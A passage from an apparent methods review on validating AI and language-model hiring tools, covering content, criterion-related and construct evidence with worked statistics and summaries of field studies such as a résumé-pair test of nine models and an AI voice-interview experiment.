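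Under the Guidelines, an employer relying on content evidence may rank people who score above a minimum only if a job analysis or other evidence shows that a higher score is likely to mean better performance. On the billing line, an agent who types 50 words a minute may keep up with any caller. If so, a model that gives extra credit for 90 ranks candidates on a difference that doesn't affect the work.

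US agencies may not enforce these limits for much longer. OPM (2026), the federal personnel office, has removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. Comparing selection criteria with the work therefore remains relevant to federal hiring.

### Can a model draft the list of requirements?

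Job analysis is slow, and employers would like to automate it. In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023) present six studies from working selection systems. In the sixth, they trained a model that extracted the required knowledge and skills from job descriptions as well as people did. They expect such a model to make job analysis more efficient as one component of the process, but doubt that it can fully replace traditional job analysis.

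The people and the model both read a description of the job, so their agreement shows that the model reads well but can't show that the description was right. If its writer forgot about angry callers, the people and the model will agree on a list of criteria that leaves out dealing with such callers.

Roy and colleagues instead had fifteen experts review résumés built from GPT-5.6's lists of qualifications. An expert can judge that a résumé suits a backend job without noticing that the list behind it omits an important qualification.

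In a stricter test, the panel would write its own list from the job analysis before seeing the model's. The auditor could then count how many of the model's items the panel accepts and how many of the panel's requirements appear in the model's list. The invented rubric above would do badly on both counts, because two of its six items hold up and they cover two of the five tasks.

### When there are thousands of features

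A fitted model may use far more features than a rubric has items. In its 2023 recommendations on AI-based hiring assessments, SIOP warned that experts may be unable to review hundreds or thousands of features, such as word use or voice pitch.

At 15 seconds a feature, an expert could rate 2,000 features in a little over eight hours. The larger problem is that even people who know the billing job can't meaningfully judge whether a slightly lower pitch or more frequent use of "however" is essential to it. Experts who took the question literally would reject almost everything, including features that do carry information about a candidate's skill. Experts who guessed would approve some features by chance. If ten experts each tossed a coin for each of 2,000 features, about 21 features would get the required nine votes.

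One way around this is to have experts validate what the model is trained to reproduce. In the first study Koenig and colleagues present, four psychologists picked seven prompts from interviews and simulated exercises as measures of one competency, providing exceptional service. Two trained experts then rated each of 7,017 responses from job applicants on a five-point scale whose points were tied to descriptions of behaviour. If their ratings differed by more than a point, they met to discuss the response until the ratings were closer. The algorithm learned to predict these ratings.

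Here a panel can inspect the prompts, the competency and the rating scale as usual. The weak point is the step from the ratings to the algorithm, because an algorithm can reproduce expert ratings using criteria the experts would reject. If good answers happen to be longer, for instance, it may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Content evidence for the scale therefore supports the algorithm only to the extent that the algorithm responds to the same things as the experts, and a high correlation between its scores and their ratings doesn't establish that.

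For a general-purpose language model, the auditor can recover the implicit weights by experiment and then show them to the panel. The weights from the freelance marketplace Malt would suit this well because there are only about ten, and each refers to something a client understands. A panel could say whether a developer's lack of history on the platform should count against them more than having the wrong main skill. Lawshe's ratio covers whether an element is essential, not how much it should count, so the experts would have to assign their own weights for the auditor to compare with the model's.

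### Do language models respond to the qualifications in the advert?

A model may not apply a rubric or a set of weights to actual résumés, even if the rubric or weights fit the job. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of résumés for which the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

They collected 186 adverts for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, from the recruiting platform Greenhouse. A language model sorted each advert's contents into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. The team then created a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, or a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred ones. They treated a candidate who has everything another candidate has, plus something else relevant,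 as the better candidate. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the résumés, in case a model favoured its own writing. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with errors, and they also dropped pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters.

Nine models then compared the pairs. Each could choose either candidate or abstain, and a model that guessed without ever abstaining would be right half the time. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of correct choices on résumés written by Claude, and the second is the share on those written by Gemini. The last column gives the share of a model's errors in which it chose the weaker candidate rather than abstaining.

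| Model | Differ by one qualification | By two | By three | Errors that chose the weaker candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% / 93% | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83% / 90% | 93% / 98% | 98% / 99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% / 88% | 94% / 96% | 98% / 98% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% / 82% | 93% / 97% | 96% / 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% / 84% | 90% / 96% | 95% / 99% | 16% |
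| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% / 73% | 84% / 93% | 91% / 95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% / 67% | 74% / 77% | 73% / 81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% / 59% | 74% / 90% | 86% / 97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% / 50% | 66% / 77% | 76% / 88% | 6% |

Most models were nearly always right when the candidates differed by three qualifications, but no model reached 95 percent accuracy when they differed by one. Castleman and colleagues think that close pairs are common in competitive hiring, which would make the first column the most important.

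When two candidates differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B scored worse than a coin toss, but nearly all its errors were abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher but often picked the weaker candidate. If its mix of abstentions and wrong picks was the same at every difficulty, it chose the weaker candidate in about 23 percent of these closest pairs, compared with about 3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. An employer who sends abstentions to a human recruiter should much prefer the larger model. An employer who settles abstentions by coin toss would get the same result from both, with the better candidate chosen about 70 percent of the time.

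Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rewrote the prompt by hand, average accuracy on software jobs fell by 6 percentage points, and Gemma's fell from 96 to 69 percent. An audit should therefore use the employer's exact prompt.

The team also tested the models on anonymised real résumés from a Reddit forum, ten each for software engineers and financial analysts. They edited the résumés to meet an advert's requirements, then added or removed qualifications as before. Accuracy on the software résumés averaged 9 percentage points lower than on synthetic ones, mostly because models abstained more. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97 to 92 percent, GPT-5 from 94 to 87, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72 to 43. The sample is small, but the result suggests that scores on synthetic résumés overstate how accurate the models are on real ones.

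These nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger, newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher. But the order of the résumés still influenced the newer models that Roy and colleagues tested.

### A right answer that comes from the advert

Castleman and colleagues call their accuracy measure "criterion validity", but it records whether a model's choices respond to the qualifications listed in the job advert, which also determines the right answer. That is much closer to content evidence. The study has no criterion in the psychologists' sense because nobody was hired, and they acknowledge in an appendix that predictive validity would require a correlation with later performance.

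It is incomplete even as content evidence, because nobody analysed the jobs. If an advert asks for five years of experience when two would be enough, a model that enforces the five years is still scored as fully correct.

Some of the recorded errors are also debatable. In one pair, the résumés differed only by a sentence in one candidate's summary about "technical curiosity and passion for staying current", and six of the nine models abstained. The scoring counts these abstentions as errors, but a sensible recruiter might also ignore a sentence that any applicant can write. In another pair, the advertised job required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". Only one résumé listed any education, a Harvard computer science degree, and seven of eight models abstained. If the other candidate's work history counted as equivalent experience, both candidates met the requirement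 and the seven models were right to abstain.

The design also leaves out the comparisons that recruiters find hardest, because it covers only pairs in which one candidate has every qualification the other has. In most real comparisons, each candidate has something the other lacks, and the choice depends on how much each qualification should count. A model could score 100 percent on this test and still weigh qualifications in a way that no expert panel would accept.

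### Equally qualified candidates

Content validation also involves checking whether a procedure responds to things unrelated to the job. To test this, Castleman and colleagues copied the base résumé, reworded the copy without changing the qualifications, and gave each version a different demographic signal. Some signals were names associated with Black or white men or women. Others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group. Because the qualifications were the same, the right response was to abstain from choosing between the two résumés.

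On software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99 percent of these equal pairs, GPT-5 in 98 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 in 95 percent, GPT-4o-mini in 72 percent, Gemma in 37 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 percent. Llama 3.3 70B abstained in 96 percent, but it also abstains readily on unequal pairs, and a model that always abstained would get a perfect score on this test. For nurse practitioner jobs, GPT-5's rate fell to 84 percent and GPT-4o-mini's to 46 percent. Models that did choose sometimes gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

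Names had little effect. When only names differed, each group won between 10 and 12 percent of its equal pairs, averaged over the models. With explicit signals, white men won 14 percent of theirs and the other three groups won between 22 and 25 percent. When forced to choose, models picked white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The gaps shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

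The paper suggests that training meant to reduce bias against minorities may have overcorrected. That is possible, but the experiment didn't vary the training. The explicit signals also convey more than race and sex, since a recruiter may reasonably give some credit for a professional award and may value some associations' awards more than others. Names alone produced almost no gap, so the effect of the awards themselves should be tested before anyone concludes that the models prefer one group.

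The appendix's race figures for software engineers are identical to its gender figures for every model, apparently through a copying error, so they can't support its claim that models able to abstain chose white software engineers more often than Black ones. That claim is the opposite of the paper's main finding on race. In the nurse practitioner figures, which don't have this problem, GPT-4o-mini chose the Black candidate in 42 percent of equal pairs and the white candidate in 21 percent, and abstained in the rest.

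## Do the model's scores predict how people perform in the job?

The constructed résumé tests measured how well models respond to the qualifications in an advert. A model can do that perfectly and still rank billing agents in an order that has little to do with how well they handle calls. Criterion-related evidence addresses this by showing whether the model's scores correlate with job performance. The correlation is quick to compute, but it is hard to find a trustworthy record of how people performed and to allow for applicants who have no record because nobody hired them.

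### The label is a criterion

A fitted model learns from labelled cases. *Machine learning applications to personnel selection* (Campion and Campion, 2023) gives job performance, application scores and past selection decisions as examples of labels. Whoever chooses the label also chooses the criterion, often by using a column already in the personnel database.

A criterion is deficient if it misses part of good performance. Sales figures, for example, leave out the hour a day an agent spends helping colleagues with difficult accounts. A model trained on those figures will give no weight to the qualities that make the agent helpful, however many records it learns from. A criterion is contaminated if something other than performance affects it, as when supervisors give higher ratings to people they like.

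A model fitted to reproduce a label also reproduces the label's faults. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, most of whom work for HireVue, make this point about the automated video interviews the company sells in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Before fitting any model to human ratings, they trained the raters extensively and checked that the raters agreed with each other.

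The common labels differ in what they record and how they go wrong:

| Label | What it records | What can contaminate it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past hiring decision | A recruiter chose this person | Recruiters' preferences, the number of vacancies, who else applied | Everything after hiring |
| Recruiter's or interviewer's rating | The impression the candidate made | Accent, appearance, polish | Everything after hiring |
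| Supervisor's rating | A manager's view of the work | Liking, knowledge of the entry score | Work the manager doesn't see |
| Turnover | The person left | Other job offers, family duties, pay | Quality of the work before leaving |
| Sales or output | A count of results | Shift, territory, type of customer | Teamwork, mistakes that surface later |

Turnover can reflect events that have little to do with the job, even though it looks like the most objective of these measures because a person has either left or stayed. In a hiring experiment at Philippine call centres, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) found that about 59 percent of leavers had left voluntarily, mainly to take another job, return to education or look after family.

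A contaminated label can make a poor model look excellent. Suppose half the variation in supervisors' ratings reflects how well agents perform, a fifth reflects how talkative they are, and the rest is random. Suppose also that talkativeness has nothing to do with performance. A model scores recorded interviews, and its scores correlate 0.9 with talkativeness and 0.1 with performance. Its correlation with the ratings is then

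0.1 × √0.5 + 0.9 × √0.2 ≈ 0.47

A validation report would show a coefficient of 0.47 for a model whose scores correlate only 0.1 with performance. Most hiring tests have coefficients far below 0.47.

Employers may start to get their performance ratings from language models too. If models can rate work reliably, employers could collect criterion data far more cheaply. *From Text to Insight* (2026), published in *Personnel Psychology*, compares several models with human evaluators on 744 pieces of knowledge work. It uses a consensus of outside experts as the standard, which is sensible because those experts are separate from both the models and the evaluators. But if one model both selects staff and rates their work, it could favour a certain writing style in both applications and reports. Its selection scores would then correlate with its performance ratings for a reason unrelated to quality.

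### Why agreement with recruiters isn't enough

Companies have thousands of past hiring decisions but far fewer records of how employees performed, so many models learn to imitate recruiters. Campion and Campion say that scoring résumés and applications is the most common current use of machine learning in selection, and they list its dependence on the quality of past screening decisions as a drawback.

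The usual terms for accuracy obscure whether a model was tested against job performance. When Campion and Campion explain accuracy measures, they use recruiters' scores as a stand-in for expected success on the job. A "true positive" is then a candidate whom both the model and the recruiters rated highly, although the term suggests someone who did well in the job. A buyer told that a model is 90 percent accurate should ask whether its predictions were compared with recruiters' scores, job performance or something else.

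Agreement with recruiters puts surprisingly loose limits on validity. Let *a* be the correlation between the model's scores and the recruiters' scores, and *c* the correlation between the recruiters' scores and performance. The model's own correlation with performance can then be anything in the range

a × c ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − c²)]

If recruiters' ratings have a validity of 0.3 and a model's scores correlate 0.9 with those ratings, the model's validity could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. The model could be much better than the recruiters, or slightly worse than choosing at random. Its scores are guaranteed to correlate positively with job performance only when the square of its correlation with the recruiters plus the square of the recruiters' validity is greater than 1. If the model differs from the recruiters only by random noise, its validity is 0.27, slightly below theirs.

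A model that imitates recruiters can also copy their mistakes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, cites a 2018 field study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues. Hires did worse on average where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the results of a job test. A model trained on those managers' decisions would learn the exceptions as well.

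Hiring records also mix up a candidate's suitability with the candidate's chance of being noticed. Zhao and Wei split the probability of a recorded success into stages, which for a hire could be:

P(hired) = P(seen) × P(interviewed, if seen) × P(hired, if interviewed)

Suppose two equally good people apply for the billing line, one on the first day and one on the tenth. There is an 80 percent chance that a recruiter opens the first application and a 10 percent chance that one opens the second. Once opened, either application has a 20 percent chance of leading to an interview, and an interview has a 50 percent chance of leading to an accepted job offer. The first applicant therefore has an 8 percent chance of getting the job, and the second has a 1 percent chance. If anything in the data reveals when people applied, a model trained on hires will score the second applicant much lower. Zhao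 and Wei recommend treating an outcome nobody could observe as missing, because counting it as a failure gives the model false training data.

Agreement is also easier to achieve when the model and the rater work from the same material. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) discusses a model that predicts a depression score from the interview that produced the score. It calls this criterion contamination, a term that dates from 1941, and warns that such results may not carry over to other samples of language. The same problem arises in hiring when a validation study compares a model's score for an interview transcript with a recruiter's rating of the same interview.

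Liff and colleagues report that their automated scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with other measures of the same competencies and 0.24 with job performance in five organisations. Some of that gap is expected, because performance records are noisy and cover only the people who got the job.

### How many people does a study need?

The number of people needed to detect a true correlation of *r* is approximately

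n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a correlation that exists, at 80 percent. The arctanh function puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is about the same size whatever the true value. The study needs about 194 people if the true correlation is 0.20, 85 if it is 0.30, and 783 if it is 0.10.

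An observed correlation of 0.20 is statistically significant with about 100 people, but a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about half the time. The estimate is still rough with 194 people, where an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.33. A company that hires 40 billing agents a year would need almost five years to reach 194.

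A model can score old applications, so the auditor can run it on everyone the company hired in the past five years and compare the scores with existing performance records. As in a predictive study, the applications come before the performance, but the auditor doesn't have to wait to see how new hires perform. The method works only if the files contain nothing that the company learned after the hiring decision. An application form that somebody later updated with a promotion, for example, would give the model information about the person's performance.

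### Allowing for the people nobody hired

Performance records exist only for people the company hired, and those people are more alike than the applicants were. If nearly every agent scored between 80 and 95 on some measure, differences in that score can't explain much of the difference in their work, even if the score would have separated them clearly from the applicants who scored 40. Psychologists call this range restriction. The standard correction for it is

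R = Ur / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, *U* is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired, and *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants. With r = 0.20 and U = 1.5,

R = (1.5 × 0.20) / √[1 + 0.04 × 1.25] ≈ 0.29

The restriction is strongest when the company has already used the score to choose people. Suppose the billing line hires the top 40 of 160 applicants strictly by the model's score, and the model's true validity is 0.40. If scores are normally distributed, the top quarter has a standard deviation about half that of the whole group, so U is about 2. The correlation among the 40 people hired would then be about 0.21. A study of 40 people would detect a correlation of that size only about one time in four, so the company could easily conclude that a good model was worthless.

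The formula depends on assumptions that are harder to defend for a model than for a typing test. It assumes that the relationship between score and performance is a straight line, with the same scatter across the whole range. If the company trained its model only on past hires, the training data contain no outcomes for the kind of applicant recruiters reject, so the model's scores for such people are extrapolations. The correction assumes that these scores predict performance as well as the others do, and it can't test whether that is true. This version also assumes that the company selected people on the score itself. If it selected them on something else, such as an interview, a different formula applies. Psychologists have disputed since 2022 how much such corrections inflated earlier estimates of validity.

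An auditor also can't calculate U without scores for the rejected applicants, so employers need to keep those scores or at least their average and spread.

### Allowing for an unreliable criterion

The other common adjustment divides the correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. If two supervisors' ratings of the same agents correlate 0.60, a correlation of 0.20 between scores and ratings becomes 0.20 / √0.60, or about 0.26. The adjusted figure estimates how well the scores predict the performance that the ratings measure imperfectly. The auditor shouldn't make the same adjustment for the model's own unreliability, because the employer has to use the scores as they are.

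The table applies both corrections to an observed correlation of 0.20, first for unreliable ratings among the people hired and then for range restriction.

| Reliability of ratings | U = 1.0 (no restriction) | U = 1.2 | U = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The same data can therefore support a validity estimate anywhere from 0.22 to 0.40, depending on two numbers that the auditor often has to borrow from other studies. Campion (2025) reviews published work in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles Be Met With Machine Learning* and puts the validity of machine-learning scores at about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected, similar to mental ability tests. In the table, an increase that large requires both the least reliable ratings and the strongest range restriction. A report should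 therefore give the uncorrected correlation first, then each correction and the source of its numbers.

Neither correction removes contamination, and the reliability correction can make its effects worse because it counts everything the supervisors agree on as performance. In the talkativeness example, two supervisors who share a taste for talkative agents would give ratings that correlate at about 0.7. Dividing 0.47 by √0.7 gives 0.56, which is even further from the model's true correlation with performance, 0.1.

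### Shrinkage, and why a random holdout is weak evidence

A model usually predicts the data used to fit it better than new data. If an analyst fits a regression to 208 people using 50 features unrelated to performance, the expected R² is 50/207, or 0.24. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between predictions and outcomes, due entirely to chance. With 2,000 people, the same features would produce a correlation of about 0.16.

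For an ordinary regression, a standard formula estimates how much of the fit is real:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here *k* is the number of features. If the 50 features produce an R² of 0.30 among 208 people, the adjusted R² is about 0.08, and the correlation falls from 0.55 to 0.28. The best possible weights for these features would achieve a correlation of 0.28. But 50 weights estimated from 208 people are far from the best, so the expected correlation on new people is only about 0.13. Random forests and neural networks have no such simple formula, so analysts measure the shrinkage directly.

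The usual method is cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the model to four of them and scores the people in the fifth. After repeating this until each part has been scored, the analyst correlates the scores with the outcomes. Any step in building the model that uses the outcomes must use only the four parts the model is fitted to. If the analyst picks the 50 best features out of 2,000 using everybody's data before splitting it, the outcomes in the fifth part have already influenced the model.

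The split also has to keep all of a person's applications together, in either the fitting data or the test data. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, about 8 percent of applicants applied more than once. If an analyst split such data by application, some people would be in both sets, and the model could score well by matching them to their records in the fitting data.

Testing on a random holdout, a randomly chosen share of the records set aside for this purpose, helps detect chance patterns but leaves most other problems in place. The people in the holdout had the same supervisors, joined in the same years and came through the same recruiters as the people in the fitting data. If the supervisors favoured talkative agents, that preference affects both sets of records, and a model that learned it will still pass. A good result shows only that the model would have predicted the same label for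 similar people at the same company in the same period.

The interview questions may also change. Koenig and colleagues distinguish accuracy for new people, which cross-validation measures, from accuracy on new questions, which employers need because old questions leak. In the first of their six studies, an algorithm trained on some questions could score answers to others, though how well it did so varied with the conditions. An employer that changes its questions every year needs to test accuracy on new questions.

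Applicants also change, for instance by using AI to prepare their materials. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites recent evidence that this can make cover letters less informative about the people who send them. A model fitted to letters from 2021 might have learned that clear writing goes with careful work. If most applicants now submit clear letters, the model will still reward clarity even though it no longer indicates careful work. A holdout taken from the 2021 letters would not reveal this. The paper also argues that large differences in people's ability to manipulate their applications cause a loss that no screening rule can fully avoid.

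On the other side, Zhao and Wei cite a 2026 study by Dabdoub and Pool that found almost no change in average scores on the operational tests it examined after ChatGPT's release. This is some evidence against mass cheating, but the correlation between scores and job performance could still have dropped, for example if weaker applicants gained from AI help while stronger ones lost ground to them.

A stronger test would fit the model to people hired up to 2024 and test it on people hired in 2025, preferably at a site with different supervisors. It would also check the scores against an outcome other than the training label. If a model trained on supervisors' ratings also predicts the share of calls settled the first time, a bias shared by the supervisors is a much less likely explanation for its accuracy.

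### Does machine learning predict better than regression?

Before language models, most researchers tested whether newer fitting methods beat ordinary regression on the same data. In 2020 Allen and colleagues compared regression with two machine-learning methods on assessment data from 208 people at a US telecommunications company, and regression generally predicted job performance better. In *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression* (2022), Epistola objects that the sample was too small, since machine-learning methods tend to overfit with fewer than about 1,000 people. Epistola also argues that other methods might have done better.

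Epistola then ran three studies of her own. Two predicted counterproductive behaviour among military cadets and midshipmen, and the third predicted employees' performance ratings. Machine learning and regression were equally valid in all three. The third study is more useful for comparing methods than as evidence about hiring, because its predictors included how often employees were late and how engaged they felt at work, which no employer can know about an applicant.

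Campion and Campion expect machine learning to help most when there are few people for each feature, and to bring only small gains in large samples. A small sample can also leave little to gain if it has few features. With 208 people and five well-chosen test scores, regression has little to overfit, so a more flexible method has little to add. If the same 208 people had answered 300 questionnaire items, ordinary regression couldn't produce a unique set of weights, and methods that keep the weights small should do better. Putka and colleagues (2018), whom Campion and Campion cite, scored individual biodata items in this way.

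Better ways of combining the same test scores therefore seem unlikely to change hiring much. Campion and Campion suggest that models add more value by scoring material that used to need a human reader, such as written answers. Studies by Koenig and colleagues support this. In one, adding machine-scored open answers to an existing set of tests improved validity slightly, with little increase in adverse impact. In another, an algorithm scored recorded answers to a job simulation at least as reliably as human raters did, and adding its scores to other tests improved prediction.

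### Studies that follow people into the job

Only some of the research uses outcomes from the job itself. Campion's review covers nearly 20 studies published in leading journals since 2016. Going by his descriptions, at least five of the articles connect machine scores to job performance or turnover:

- Sajjadiani and colleagues (2019) predicted performance and turnover among schoolteachers from their applications.
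- Koenig and colleagues used assessments to predict supervisors' ratings of managers and technical professionals, and to predict both performance and turnover among warehouse workers.
- Landers and colleagues (2023) combined existing scores to predict job performance.
- Liff and colleagues predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance workers from video interviews.
- Campion and others (2024) found that scoring applicants' past experience by machine improved the prediction of performance and reduced adverse impact.

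Much of the rest compares machine scores with human ratings or personality questionnaires. Campion notes that the personality studies he lists did not examine job performance. These include Hickman and colleagues' 2022 study of automated video interviews, and SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* also lists this as a limitation of the study.

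These results support Campion's conclusion that machine-learning scores can predict performance about as well as established tests. However, several of the researchers work for companies that sell or use such systems, including HireVue, Modern Hire and Amazon, and a company has little reason to publish a validation study that failed. Most of the outcomes are also supervisors' ratings, which have the weaknesses already described.

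Computer science research on recruitment tracks people after hiring even less often. In Zhao and Wei's map of 40 works, one reports what happened to people after they started work. The others mostly measure how well a system matches past applications, how often recruiters click, or whether an agent completes a search. Zhao and Wei chose the works to illustrate the field, so the map can't give a reliable percentage for the field as a whole, but it fits the general pattern.

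The exception is Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the largest study of AI interviews to date that includes employment outcomes. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI and the human recruiters followed the same interview guide. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer. The table compares the two groups that had no choice.

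| Outcome | Human interviewer (13,557 applications) | AI interviewer (40,103 applications) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) |
| Still employed after one month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) |
| Share of starters still employed after one month | 82.0% | 81.9% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, 18 percent more likely to start and 17 percent more likely to be employed a month later. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse or no better. Applicants were assigned to interviewers at random, so the AI interview almost certainly caused these differences.

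The last row, which follows from the two above it, shows that people who started the job stayed at the same rate in both groups, so the gain in retention came entirely from more people starting. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6 percent advantage in retention among candidates who accepted an offer and started, but Jabarian and Henkel calculated that figure among everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

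Jabarian thinks the AI draws out better information, which "predicts real match quality". If recruiters had simply made more offers to weaker candidates, more of the new hires might have left early, but that didn't happen. However, recruiters may still have lowered their hiring standard. They gave higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, mostly by moving people from low to medium. If recruiters' scores barely predict who stays for a month, a lower standard would also leave retention unchanged. We can't tell from the published counts which explanation is right. A direct test would correlate recruiters' scores with retention separately in each group.

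The interview transcripts don't settle the question either. AI interviews covered more topics than human interviews, 6.8 on average against 5.5, and produced more of the speech patterns that were associated with offers in human interviews. The researchers describe this as more hiring-relevant information, but they judge relevance by the recruiters' own offers, so the measure has the same weakness as any label based on past decisions. Covering more topics could also raise the number of people who start the job without improving selection, if applicants who learned more about the shifts and the commute were less likely to accept a job and then not start it.

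Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add, in a version revised in September 2026, that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can conduct this kind of interview without harming the results. It provides no validity coefficient for an AI's judgment of candidates, because the AI did not evaluate them.

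*Better Together* (2025), a second field study of AI interviews, measures outcomes closer to the hiring decision. The interviews were for roles that require technical skills such as JavaScript. In one experiment, about 21 percent of candidates who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill that the AI then rated at the lowest level. The interviews could be a valuable check on résumés if the AI's ratings are right. To test the ratings, an independent expert scored 60 of the interviews. The outcomes, though, are whether candidates passed a later human interview and whether their LinkedIn profiles indicated employment within five months. *Better Together* acknowledges that it has no data on retention or productivity after hiring.

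The evidence is newer and more limited for language models that score candidates themselves. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* adapts a structured interview to a chatbot and compares several ways of scoring personality from the answers, including prompting a language model with no special training for the task. People wrote much less to the chatbot than they said in human interviews, so there was less to score. The paper still found that the machine scores had incremental validity, meaning they improved prediction beyond the study's other measures.

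Couvillion (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, compared a language model's ratings of workplace competencies with those of a model trained for that task, using samples of 636 and 103 employees. The language model's ratings improved prediction of the criterion more. If this result holds up, employers could avoid collecting thousands of labelled examples, which is expensive and can contaminate the labels. They would still need a lot of outcome data to check the scores, because small samples give imprecise estimates. With 103 people, for example, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.38.

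## Do the scores measure the quality they are said to measure?

Software that scores interviews often reports a score for each of several named qualities, such as 82 for communication and 64 for conscientiousness. Recruiters act on the names, for instance by putting a candidate with a low conscientiousness score on a closely supervised team. The scores therefore need construct evidence, meaning evidence that they measure the qualities they are named for, even if they predict performance well.

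### Two qualities, each measured twice

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the standard way to test whether scores measure the quality they are said to measure. Their multitrait-multimethod table lists the correlation between every pair of measures when two or more qualities are each measured by two or more methods.

Suppose a model scores recorded interviews with 200 of the phone company's agents for communication and conscientiousness. Two colleagues of each agent then rate the agent on the same two qualities, based on months of working together. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

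| | Model: communication | Model: conscientiousness | Colleagues: communication | Colleagues: conscientiousness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: communication | (0.90) | | | |
| Model: conscientiousness | 0.75 | (0.85) | | |
| Colleagues: communication | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Colleagues: conscientiousness | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | (0.70) |

The model's communication scores correlate fairly well (0.50) with the colleagues' ratings of communication, which is convergent evidence. There is also discriminant evidence, because the same scores correlate only 0.20 with the colleagues' ratings of conscientiousness. These results give some support for interpreting the scores as a measure of communication.

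The conscientiousness score does badly. It correlates 0.25 with the colleagues' ratings of conscientiousness and 0.40 with their ratings of communication. It also correlates 0.75 with the model's own communication score, although the colleagues see the two qualities as largely separate (0.30). Correcting the 0.75 for the unreliability of both scores gives

0.75 / √(0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.86

The same calculation for the colleagues gives 0.40. The calculation uses both reliabilities because the issue is whether two scores measure the same thing. The model's two scores both seem to measure something close to communication, under different names.

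With 200 agents, sampling error gives the correlation of 0.25 a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.38, and the correlation of 0.40 an interval of about 0.28 to 0.51. The auditor would need more agents to be sure that the second correlation is larger. The gap between 0.75 and 0.30 is far too large to be due to chance.

The choice of human raters affects how strong the evidence is. *Developing and validating automated scoring for an audio constructed response simulation* describes a simulation that 3,174 recent hires at a large technology company took. Experts rated the recorded answers for interpersonal and decision-making skills, and the researchers trained a language-processing model on those ratings. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.66 to 0.74. That is good evidence that the model can copy the experts, but weaker evidence that it measures the skills, since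 both judged the same recordings. Comparing the model's scores with ratings from the hires' colleagues would be a harder test.

### Scores with hundreds of ingredients

With an ordinary questionnaire, a psychologist can also look inside the score. If ten items all measure conscientiousness, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. This is evidence about internal structure, and the usual summary is coefficient alpha:

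alpha = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.30 have an alpha of 0.81.

This evidence is hard to get for a model that combines many loosely related traces of behaviour, as SIOP acknowledges in its 2023 recommendations. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, distinguish answers a candidate gives on purpose from incidental data, such as voice quality, facial movements or mouse clicks in a game. Nobody has a theory of how pause length and click speed should correlate if both reflect conscientiousness, so there is no expected structure to check the data against.

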